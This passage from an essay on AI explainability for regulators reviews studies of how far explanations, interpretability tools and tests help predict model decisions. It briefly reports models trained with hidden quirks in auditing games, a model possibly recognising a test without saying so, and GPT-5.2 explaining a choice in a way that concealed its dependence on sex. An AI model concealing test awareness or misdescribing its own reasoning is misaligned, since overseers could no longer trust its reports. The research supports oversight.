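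In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted what the network would do with an altered version of a case, before and after seeing an explanation of the original. Hase and Bansal chose a set of cases on which the network was right half the time, so students could not succeed by working out the true answer.

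They compared five kinds of explanation. LIME gives weights to the features that mattered in one case. Anchor gives a condition under which the output will very probably stay the same. A third method changes the input step by step until the output flips, much like the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues recommend. The fourth uses a network that classifies each case by its similarity to stored examples, and shows the most similar one. The fifth combines the other four.

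Without explanations, students were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records. LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11 points, and the stored examples raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. Neither the other methods nor the combination had a clear effect in either test. Even the two gains are uncertain, because their margins of error were almost 9 points either way and Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, of which about one would look significant by luck. With so few students, the experiment could also have missed real benefits.

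One example suggests why explanations fail. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. The students then had to predict the rating of a version that began "A teary film". The explanation covered only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so even if it was accurate for the first version, it didn't help them predict the rating of the second.

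Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings didn't predict whether the students answered correctly. The combined explanation got some of the highest ratings but produced no clear improvement. A regulator therefore can't assume that an explanation works just because borrowers or bank staff find it satisfying.

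### Language models that explain themselves

Nobody can work out a large language model's output on a worksheet, but the model can generate an explanation of its answer. Even if that explanation doesn't describe the real computation, it might help people predict the model's next answer.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The models explained their answers, either by reasoning step by step beforehand or by justifying the answer afterwards. Two other language models, one stronger than the other, then predicted how the first three would answer related questions. Explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. The stronger predictor gained less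 because it was already more accurate without explanations. For example, when the related question included some relevant facts, it was right 63% of the time without any explanation, compared with 41% for the weaker one.

Some of those gains may have come from predictors guessing more often. Random guessing would score 50% on yes-or-no questions, so a score of 41% suggests that predictors could decline to guess and that declining counted as a failure. Hong and Roth also ran the test with people, using GPT-4's answers to 50 questions with seven follow-ups each, and explanations improved their predictions too. The test with people is valuable because researchers now mostly use language models as stand-ins for human readers.

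Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a larger test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned records from seven public datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to resign. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer about a similar record, with and without seeing the explanation. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 points on average.

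These gains look small next to Hong and Roth's, but a predictor that is already good has little room to improve. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% with one, they have gained 6 of a possible 20 points, a normalized gain of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37% on this measure, so even the best explanations left almost two thirds of the prediction errors.

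Some explanations misled the predictors. After reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong in about 15% of cases for the weakest models and about 7% for leading models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a car should do if it would kill four men by driving straight on and four women by swerving. It chose to drive on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, so that driving on would kill the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

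Anyone who read only the first answer would have thought that it didn't depend on the person's sex. Mayne and colleagues didn't find that explanations generally conceal this kind of bias. When models predicted someone's income, changing the person's race or sex didn't make a misleading explanation more likely, while changing their education made one about 40% more likely. The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to the task. That is reassuring for anyone worried that models deliberately hide bias, but it doesn't help an official much, because misleading explanations look like all the others and she would meet one in roughly every fourteen cases.

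### Why the results conflict

Gains of 30 points, 4 points and zero can't all measure the same thing. They depend partly on how well predictors do without an explanation, which the normalized gain corrects for, and partly on the task.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave three small open models questions about Wikipedia passages. Step-by-step reasoning raised a predictor's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while justifications written after the answer added only 3 or 4. In their other experiment, the two had been about equally useful. Among feature attributions, identifying the sentence that most influenced the model added 10 to 17 points, but identifying the most influential word added almost nothing.

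Hong and Roth then gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model. Llama 3's reasoning had added 24 points for predicting Llama 3 itself, and it still added 18 for the other models, so about three quarters of the benefit had little to do with Llama 3. In one example, the question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning was that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The predictor correctly concluded that the model would not give a date, but any careful reader would have refused too. An explanation like this helps people predict a model when it behaves sensibly, but regulators worry more about the cases in which it doesn't.

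Mayne and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing each model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answers. A model's own explanations were more useful, even when the other models were stronger. They infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no sign of such knowledge. They trained two small models on data about their own behaviour and about each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. The experiments used different tasks and models of very different sizes, so the disagreement is unresolved.

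Results also depend on what researchers change between one question and the next. If they alter words at random, they can produce patients who could not exist. If they change too much, they test something other than the explanation. Mayne and colleagues cite an example from earlier work, in which a model's explanation for answering that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. A reader who understands this still can't predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because the explanation doesn't show what weight the model would give for the bill. Mayne and colleagues avoided both problems by using real records that, in most of their datasets, differed in at most two features. This also makes their test the closest to credit scoring, where an official might compare two similar applicants.

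Chance also limits how well anyone can predict a language model, because its answers can vary from run to run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model's explanations can vary too. If a model approves an applicant in eight runs out of ten, even someone who understands it perfectly will mispredict two in ten on average. Mayne and colleagues collected one answer per question, so some of the errors they counted may have been unavoidable. For language models, premise 1 should be about how often the model will give each answer.

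### Translating a network's internals

Researchers also try to read the network directly instead of relying on the model's own explanations. As a network processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a small number of components, each with a short description. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in free-form text. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations.

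All three tools have helped in "auditing games", in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and investigators try to find it. For example, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, investigators can look for a concept that is active in the network but does not appear in the conversation. It was unclear whether the tools would also help with behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a model.

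In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues reported a test of this. They ran several language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collected 30 responses to each. An AI investigator picked out odd behaviour and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 was explaining computer code and gave the wrong range for a function that produces random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it.

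Karvonen and colleagues then showed another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some cases it could also use one of the three tools up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions. The researchers got the same result when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions, and after an AI agent spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

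The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

That measure is harsh, since a description can be useful without stating a cause. It also covers only one tool. Karvonen and colleagues left out methods that alter a network's activations to see what happens, because using them would have come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict. They also didn't test methods that trace how a network's parts are connected, and they suggest that causes may be visible only at that level. But they chose these three tools because each had worked before, so the failure can't be blamed on a poor selection.

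Supporters of such tools often say they are meant to suggest possible causes for researchers to check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues reviewed four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained badly translated examples. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone.

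Anthropic nevertheless uses such tools to assess new models, for example to find out whether a model has recognised a test without saying so. There are no known answers to such questions to check the tools against, and Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic mostly presents the results with caveats. A regulator would be relying on the tools where their errors are hardest to detect.

Training may produce better explanations. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the causes their investigator found. The resulting explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The models learned more reliably to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour, but these predictions don't explain the behaviour.

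### What is left of premise 1

Premise 1 depends on what "knows how a model makes decisions" means. If it means being able to carry out the calculation, the premise is true but uninformative, because a computer can do the calculation for someone who understands nothing about the model. If it means having read the rule, the premise holds reasonably well when the rule has only two features and a constant. It fails for casual readers of an eight-feature sum and for people who have just worked through a three-unit network by hand.

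A weaker version of the premise holds. Someone who reads a simple model in search of faults can predict where it will go wrong without knowing every output, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did when they noticed the weight on bathrooms. An official could do the same with the three-line scorecard but not with the 500 trees, so with an inscrutable model she loses a guide to which cases to examine. She could probably never have predicted most decisions in her head, even with the simpler credit models that lenders used decades ago.

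Nobody yet knows how language models make decisions in the sense premise 1 requires, so the experiments on them test the premise only indirectly, using substitutes for that knowledge. The best substitutes remove about a third of a predictor's errors. Future methods may do better, although theorems limit how short a faithful explanation of a complex model can be.

Premise 5, which says that reading the mechanism is the only way to predict decisions, looks less plausible than premise 1. In each of these experiments, the researchers found out what the model would do by running it. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction task has no practical use in itself, since anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens.

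## Mathematical limits on short and faithful explanations

The people in those experiments were mostly students and online workers with little time, so more patient readers or clearer explanations might have led to better results. But part of the difficulty would remain for any reader, because there are far more possible models than short descriptions.

### Counting rules and pages

Suppose a lender asks each applicant n yes-or-no questions and bases its decision only on the answers. With two questions, there are four kinds of applicant. The lender can approve or refuse each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. With n questions, there are 2ⁿ kinds of applicant and 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules. Specifying one of these rules takes up to 2ⁿ bits, one for each kind of applicant.

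A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, holds 24,000 bits. That is enough for any rule on 14 yes-or-no questions, which needs at most 16,384 bits, but not for every rule on 15, which can need 32,768. There are 2^32,768 rules on 15 questions but only 2^24,000 possible pages, so most of these rules can't fit on one page in any notation.

Unlike an arbitrary rule, a trained model that predicts repayment must contain some regularity, which makes a shorter description possible. Under an arbitrary rule, the decision about one kind of applicant is no evidence about any other kind, so nobody could learn the rule from past loans. The 500 trees from the earlier example contain up to 31,500 tests and 32,000 results. At 22 bits per test (six to name one of the 40 features and 16 for the threshold) and 16 bits per result, the whole model fits into about 1.2 million bits, or 50 pages. An arbitrary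 rule on 40 yes-or-no questions could fill 46 million pages. Counting therefore shows that some rules have no one-page description, but not whether this model has one.

### What a simpler explanation must get wrong

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a second, simpler model that approximates the original. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a model's outputs. An explanation's measured length can be shorter than any version a person has found, because the shortest program can exploit any regularity, including those nobody has noticed.

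Rao proves that if an explanation g is sufficiently less complex than a model f, the two give different outputs for at least one input. This holds whenever K(g) < K(f) − c, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes a function and c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so the shortest program for f could not be longer. This limit applies to exact explanations, however skilled the reader is.

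The result depends on requiring an exact description. Suppose a model consists of a three-line scorecard and 10,000 exceptions, scattered at random among a trillion possible applicants. An exact description has to identify every exception, which takes about a dozen pages. The scorecard alone is wrong about only one possible applicant in 100 million, and most officials would accept it as an explanation.

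Rao also gives a minimum for the size of the worst error, which is the smallest possible gap between one of the model's outputs and some other output. If the model only approves or refuses, this means at least one wrong decision. If its score can be any real number, the minimum is zero. Either way, the minimum doesn't rise as the model becomes more complex.

For rules picked at random, the calculation in Rao's proof supports a stronger result, that any explanation up to about 18% as long as the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs. With 15 questions, a quarter-page explanation would almost certainly misdescribe a random rule for at least a quarter of the kinds of applicant. Rao claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but that can't be right, because someone could list the answers for 60% of the inputs,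 guess the more common answer for the rest, and be wrong about at most 20%.

Real models fall between the scorecard and the random table. Rao considers smooth models, whose scores can change only at a limited rate as the inputs change. An explanation of such a model can divide each feature's range into slices and give one score for each combination of slices. With ten slices per feature, there are 100 combinations for two features and 10⁴⁰ for 40 features. Rao concludes that the complexity of explanations grows exponentially with the number of features.

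The grid is only one way to write the explanation, and a shorter one may also be enough. Rao derives a minimum that grows only in proportion to the number of features. Some smooth models need nearly the whole grid, because their scores rise or dip slightly in each cell independently of the others. A model that ignores 38 of its 40 features needs far less. Real applicants also don't fill the grid, since income, debts and age tend to move together. Rao shows that the size needed depends on the number of dimensions along which the data actually vary, which might be 10 for data with 1,000 recorded features.

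### Whether the regulatory trilemma follows

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error all at once. The proof assumes that an explanation's error stops being negligible once the model is complex enough. But the proof relies on a lower bound on the worst-case error that doesn't depend on complexity, so it establishes only that a short explanation of a complex model is not exact.

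The result about random rules supports a weaker version of the trilemma. If a law allowed any model, some permitted models would have no short explanation with a small error. But the trilemma wrongly treats capability and complexity as the same thing. A random table is as complex as a rule can be, yet it predicts nothing, so a lender has no use for it.

Some of Rao's advice is sound even without the trilemma. Rao recommends that regulations set explicit limits on an explanation's complexity and error, with separate limits for each purpose. Read literally, a law that required "full explainability" and set no tolerance for error would require an explanation about as long as the shortest program that reproduces the model.

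Other recommendations are harder to defend. Rao wants regulators to assess in advance whether an explanation of the required length and accuracy is possible. A firm can prove that one is possible by producing it. If the firm claims that none exists, the regulator has no general way to check, because no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every model. Rao also suggests either relaxing standards for models with many features or requiring that they use fewer. Relaxing the standards would reward lenders for adding features.

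### One case or every case

An explanation is globally faithful if it matches the model for every input, and locally faithful if it does so for inputs close to one case. Rao proves that, for a given length, the best local explanations have on average no more error than the best global one, because the global explanation can also serve as each local explanation.

Local explanations can also be much shorter. Suppose a score changes by at most two points per £1,000 of income, and an error of 10 points is acceptable. If an applicant scores 164, "the score is about 164" is a faithful explanation for any otherwise identical applicant whose income is within £5,000 of hers. Rao claims that explanations stay nearly as short for wider neighbourhoods, because a short program could look up the right score for each small region. But the program would have to contain those scores or calculate them from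 the model, so Rao's proof works only for small neighbourhoods.

Local explanations are short because they cover little. In the 500 trees, the effect of a missed payment varies so much between applicants that a figure can be faithful for one and badly wrong for another. An ombudsman handling one complaint needs only that applicant's figure, but a supervisor would need to know how many other people each figure applies to. She could collect local explanations until they covered everyone, but together they might be as long as the global explanation she was trying to avoid.

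### A limit for models that produce long answers

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the task is complex, the model performs it well, people can understand the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. The theorem also covers language models. They don't define understanding and assume only that an explanation must be short enough to read. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, takes up 56 billion bits at eight bits per parameter. Its code and parameters are a completely faithful explanation, but reading them day and night would take about 14 years.

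In Suzuki and Wang's definition, an explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone likes. Let x be a prompt and y the desired answer. Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives this answer, C(y|x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces y from x, and ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits. Then, for some constant c,

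−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The proof uses data compression. Anyone who has the explanation knows how likely each answer is, and can give short codes to likely answers and long codes to unlikely ones. For example, an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,024 gets a code of about 10 bits. The answer can be reconstructed from the explanation and the code, so their combined length can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the answer.

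Suppose the shortest program for the desired answer has 10,000 bits and the model gives that answer a probability of 2^−2,000. The explanation must then have at least 8,000 bits, or a third of a page, if we ignore the logarithm of ℓ and the constant. If a better model raises the probability to 2^−500, the minimum rises to 9,500 bits. Explaining one case at a time doesn't avoid this limit, because the theorem applies even to an explanation of the model's behavior on a single prompt.

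The theorem does not limit explanations when the answer is short. A program that prints "approve" or "refuse" needs only a few characters, so C(y|x) is always small for a lender's decision about one applicant, and the inequality allows an explanation of any length. A score between 0 and 1,000 adds only about 10 bits. A lender therefore cannot use the theorem to justify failing to explain its decisions.

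Even for language models, it is unclear how much the theorem requires of an explanation. A long answer takes many bits to specify, but many of those bits may specify arbitrary choices of wording. If a thousand phrasings are equally good, a good model spreads its probability over them, and the first term of the inequality accounts for the choice among them. Suzuki and Wang show that if they measure the task by its average unpredictability instead of C(y|x), the inequality implies nothing about the length of the explanation. They also construct a task for which using C(y|x) does make a difference, but its only right answer is one long string without any pattern.

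Nobody can compute whether writing and answering questions resemble that task, so Suzuki and Wang appeal to history instead. Programs generated text poorly until developers built very large models, which suggests that no short program can do it well. This inference is reasonable, but it comes from experience with language models, not from the theorem.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that governance should start from the assumption that explanations are always incomplete. That is probably right for large language models, but "always" goes too far, since a scorecard is a short and complete explanation of itself. The theorem also doesn't cover an explanation that is 99% faithful, a case they leave for later research, so it can't be used to decide how much error a regulator should accept. They recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its application, which is sensible but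 requires knowing which parts matter.

### What an explanation adds to the decision

Most refused applicants receive only a local explanation and have to infer from it what the model would do in other cases. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) compares what a person could infer before and after receiving such an explanation.

Günther and colleagues assume that the applicant knows what type of model the bank uses, such as a decision tree. Her own result rules out every tree that would have given her a different result. The explanation may rule out more. They call it informative if, for a large enough random sample of other applicants, there is some chance that it rules out a pattern of results that was possible before. This is a weak requirement, but common explanation methods fail to meet it when the model can be arbitrarily complex.

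| Explanation | Adds nothing for | Becomes informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how steeply the output changes at this case) | Differentiable models, even with a limit on steepness | The steepness is limited and can change only gradually |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | The trees have a known maximum depth |
| Anchor | Decision trees of any depth, if the condition has exceptions | The condition has no exceptions, or the trees have a known maximum depth |
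| Counterfactual | Decision trees of any depth, and continuous models | It is the closest case with a different result, or the trees have a known maximum depth |

For example, Wachter and colleagues describe a refused applicant who earns £30,000 and would have got the loan at £45,000. A decision tree of unlimited depth could approve her at exactly £45,000 and refuse her at £44,999 and £45,001. Every pattern of decisions is therefore still possible for any list of applicants with other incomes. The other proofs also alter the model only in regions too small to affect anyone on the list. More explanations of the same kind don't help, because the model can satisfy any finite number of them in this way.

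She learns much more if the bank guarantees that £45,000 is the closest income at which it would approve her. She then knows that it would refuse her at any income between £30,000 and £45,000. But Günther and colleagues point out that the software in use searches for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

The negative results depend on counting only what the applicant can rule out with certainty. If she made the reasonable assumption that no bank would approve one income but refuse those just above and below it, an ordinary counterfactual would be useful. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to later work. Their results also concern a person who knows only the type of model, not an official who can run it and test it at £46,000. They cover tabular data, such as loan applications, but not text.

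The positive results are weak too. One could rewrite the 500 trees as a single tree with a depth of up to 3,000. But the proof that SHAP is informative for trees of depth K uses samples of about 2^K cases. That is about 64 applicants for a depth of 6, and more applicants than there are atoms in the universe for a depth of 3,000. Günther and colleagues also acknowledge that an informative explanation may not be useful.

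Their advice follows more closely from their theorems than Rao's does. They recommend adding facts about the model's complexity or stability to the explanation, and the theorems identify facts that make a difference. For instance, a bank could guarantee that its decision would be the same for any income within £1,000 of the applicant's. The applicant couldn't check this guarantee, so it would be of little use unless someone with access to the model could.

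### Attributions and changed inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that when SHAP or a similar method attributes a 12-point drop in an applicant's score to her income, it doesn't follow that a higher income would raise the score. An applicant who reads this explanation will probably conclude that it would.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if the features' contributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction. It is linear if each feature gets the contribution it would get on its own when the model's features don't interact.

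A model with only one feature shows the problem. Suppose the score depends only on income, an applicant with £30,000 scores 100, and the average score is 112. Completeness requires income's contribution to be 100 − 112 = −12, whatever the model does at £31,000. The score there might rise to 102 in one model but fall to 98 in another, where it climbs only above £40,000, steeply enough to keep the average at 112. The applicant would see the same attribution in both cases, but a £1,000 raise would help her under the first model and hurt her under the second.

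In the general version, a user has to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near one case, such as whether the score rises or falls with income. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if she relies only on the attributions, her accuracy in the worst case, over all the models that fit either hypothesis, is no better than random guessing.

It is equally wrong to infer that a feature with a contribution of zero has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's estimate of survival.

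The theorem assumes that the model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way far from her, and that the average includes people far from her. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't. With a linear model, the applicant's reasoning would be sound, because if her income is below average and its contribution is negative, the weight on income must be positive.

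Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on eight standard datasets and found that the methods can fail on average, not only in the worst cases covered by the theorem. They report that simpler methods, such as the gradient, are often more reliable. However, a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and an applicant may want to know the effect of another £15,000.

They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly with changed inputs, which can work better than many complex attribution methods. This follows from the theorem, because the outputs directly show what the attributions leave open. Requiring banks to supply SHAP values would not ensure that applicants learned whether a higher income would help. A regulation could instead require banks to say whether a stated increase, such as £5,000, would help. Finding out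 takes one more run of the model, and the answer fits on one line even if the model's shortest description fills 50 pages.

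## Predicting outputs without understanding the mechanism

A bank can rerun its model with £5,000 added to an applicant's income and get a prediction without following the calculation. This counts against the claim in the first half of premise 5 that reading the mechanism is the only way to predict a model's decisions. How badly that claim fails depends on what a regulator wants to predict.

### One case, many cases and the worst case

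An ombudsman may want to know what a lender's model would have decided if an applicant's file had been correct. She can ask the lender to run the corrected file, if the lender kept the version of the model it used at the time. The lender's model of 500 decision trees always gives the same score for the same file, so one run is enough. A language model's answers vary between runs, so she would need perhaps 20 runs and would get the proportion that approved the loan.

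A supervisor who checks capital or discrimination wants a rate, such as the share of applicants over 60 whom the model refuses. She can estimate it by running the model on a random sample of files.

Other officials want a guarantee that a model will never do something, however unusual the input. Testing a sample of inputs can't provide this, because an untested input may be the exception, but testing every input can. A lender that asks 40 yes-or-no questions can receive about 1.1 trillion different sets of answers, and a computer that scores a million a second would get through them in 13 days. But 10,000 common words can form 10⁸⁰ different strings of 20 words, so nobody will ever test every prompt on a language model.

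Developers can also guarantee some properties of a model's outputs by how they build it. Suppose a lender forces each of its model's 500 trees to give no extra points for an additional missed payment. Then no applicant's total score can rise because of an additional missed payment. A computer can check the trees one at a time, and the guarantee holds even though nobody can follow them all together. But it covers only the property the lender built in, and nobody can define "never give dangerous advice" precisely enough to prove that a model satisfies it.

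### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of cases. The probability that it passes n independent tests without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on p, statisticians usually look for the value at which this probability is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A model that passes 3,000 tests could still fail once in 1,000 cases. If it makes a million decisions a day, that would be 1,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million tests without a failure.

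This calculation doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies equally to the three-line scorecard, the 500 trees and the largest language model. The first half of premise 5 is false where a regulator needs only a rate.

The time needed for testing varies enormously, though. A laptop could test the 500 trees on 3 million loan applications within minutes, as long as a program can recognise a failure, such as a score that rises after a missed payment. Testing language models on long tasks takes much longer. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated several cybersecurity exercises that each took a model between 10 and 34 hours. Three million runs of 10 hours would take one copy of the model about 3,400 years.

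The bound also holds only if the tests are independent and the tester draws them at random from the cases the model will meet in use. Three thousand slightly altered copies of one application provide little more evidence than one test. A firm can also invalidate the calculation by testing many versions and submitting one that passes by luck. If 20 versions each fail once in 1,000 cases, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes all 3,000 tests.

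### The case against extrapolating from tests

Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that tests cannot justify any confidence in a neural network. He says engineers test a device to confirm a theory of it, then use the theory to predict how the device will behave in untested situations. In his example, a program multiplies numbers by looking up the answer in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, he writes, "all we can say is that it works for those test cases". He thinks the same is true of neural networks, because a theory of one would be a list of billions of weights, and the only way to predict anything from the list would be to run the network.

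Worden is right that no number of tests can show that every entry in the table is correct. But if the 120 multiplications are a random sample of the ones people will ask for, we can be 95% confident that the program fails on at most about 2.5% of them, whatever the rest of the table contains. Worden also accepts that a self-driving taxi is safe if nobody can sabotage it and its expected safety is better than a human driver's, which can't be established without counting accidents.

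His argument is much stronger when conditions change. If people start multiplying larger numbers than before, the old sample provides no evidence about the new requests, while a theory of multiplication would cover both. He proposes enclosing the network in conventional software that can block its outputs, so that engineers can prove something about the whole system without a theory of the network. This seems a sensible way to get some worst-case guarantees, although somebody still has to specify which outputs to block.

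The other part of his claim, that running a network is the only way to predict it, is empirical. Researchers have now predicted language models' behaviour on prompts they had not yet run.

### Getting more out of each test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely a model is to fail, whereas an ordinary test records only whether it failed. A model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still comply once in 100,000 attempts. Researchers can often calculate such small probabilities from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without generating 100,000 answers.

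Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities tends to rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts causes a failure once in 10⁸ attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 causes one once in 10⁴. The exponent has halved with ten times as many prompts. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts will cause a failure once in 10² attempts, and the most dangerous of 100,000 once in ten. A developer who had seen no failures in 1,000 tests could predict from this trend that failures would occur as the number of prompts grew.

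They tried the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous mistake because it falsely reassures the developer. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

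This method needs far fewer tests than the 3/n bound, but it relies on the extra assumption that the trend continues beyond the sample. Both methods assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in use. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, but did not test this case.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues address the problem of new kinds of task. They wrote 18 scales for the demands of a question, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, or how unusual the question is. A language model rates each question on each scale, following written instructions. For example, suppose Anne moves a marble while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.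 A model that can handle only level 2 on a scale will probably fail a question that rates 4 on it.

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. For each model, they trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They scored each program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting from the model's average mark alone, because that gives every question the same chance.

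The programs scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of their training, and 0.75 when Zhou and colleagues left out whole benchmarks (published collections of test questions). A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the question matched the programs on familiar tasks but did worse on new ones. It also took 300 hours to train for each model, compared with four seconds for the programs.

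This is evidence that descriptions people can understand may predict better in new situations than descriptions they can't. But although the 18 scales and a further rating for how hard the answer is to guess are easy to understand, the program that combines them is not, because it is a collection of decision trees, like the lender's model. The program also predicts only whether an answer will be right, not what the model will say when it is wrong, and few of the questions required a model to take actions.

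### Training one model to forecast another

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) forecast a model's behaviour from one complete run, including the reasoning it writes before it answers. One task is to estimate how likely the model is to give the same answer if run again. The other is to estimate how much removing each part of the prompt would reduce the chance of that answer. If a lender used a language model to assess applications, a refused applicant might want to know whether she would have got the loan on another run and which paragraph of her file led to the refusal.

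They mainly studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose training data are public. They ran it ten times on each prompt and ten times on each version of the prompt with a part removed. The prompts came from three datasets: factual claims to check against evidence from Wikipedia, artificial logic puzzles, and mathematical word problems. They then trained a copy of OLMo to output the estimates instead of text. For comparison, they asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to make the same estimates from the same runs. They repeated the experiment on two of the datasets with a second model, Qwen3.5-2B.

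The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if the estimates put the cases in exactly the right order and 0 if the order is unrelated to the truth.

| Model and task | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, effect of removing a part | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| OLMo, same answer again | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Qwen, effect of removing a part | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
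| Qwen, same answer again | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The forecasters did better than the larger models in every comparison, while using less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computing power for each forecast. Levy and colleagues infer that a model's written reasoning contains information about its future behaviour that ordinary reading misses. Their results support this for repeated answers, where removing the reasoning lowered the correlation from 0.57 to 0.32. On the other task, removing it lowered the correlation only from 0.72 to 0.71, although they describe the loss as substantial. The forecaster apparently learned nearly everything it needed for that task from the prompt and the answer.

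The forecasters performed much worse on datasets they had not been trained on. When Levy and colleagues trained them on two datasets and tested them on the third, the correlations for repeated answers were 0.24, 0.12 and 0.005. Further training on the new dataset raised all three, but the highest was only 0.54. A lender that began using its model for a new type of loan would therefore have to collect new runs and retrain the forecaster before relying on it.

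### Clues inside the network

Behavioural tests are least informative about unfamiliar inputs, so it would be valuable to predict a model's behaviour on those inputs from its internals. Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit from three tools for translating the internals of language models. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, had more success with much smaller networks.

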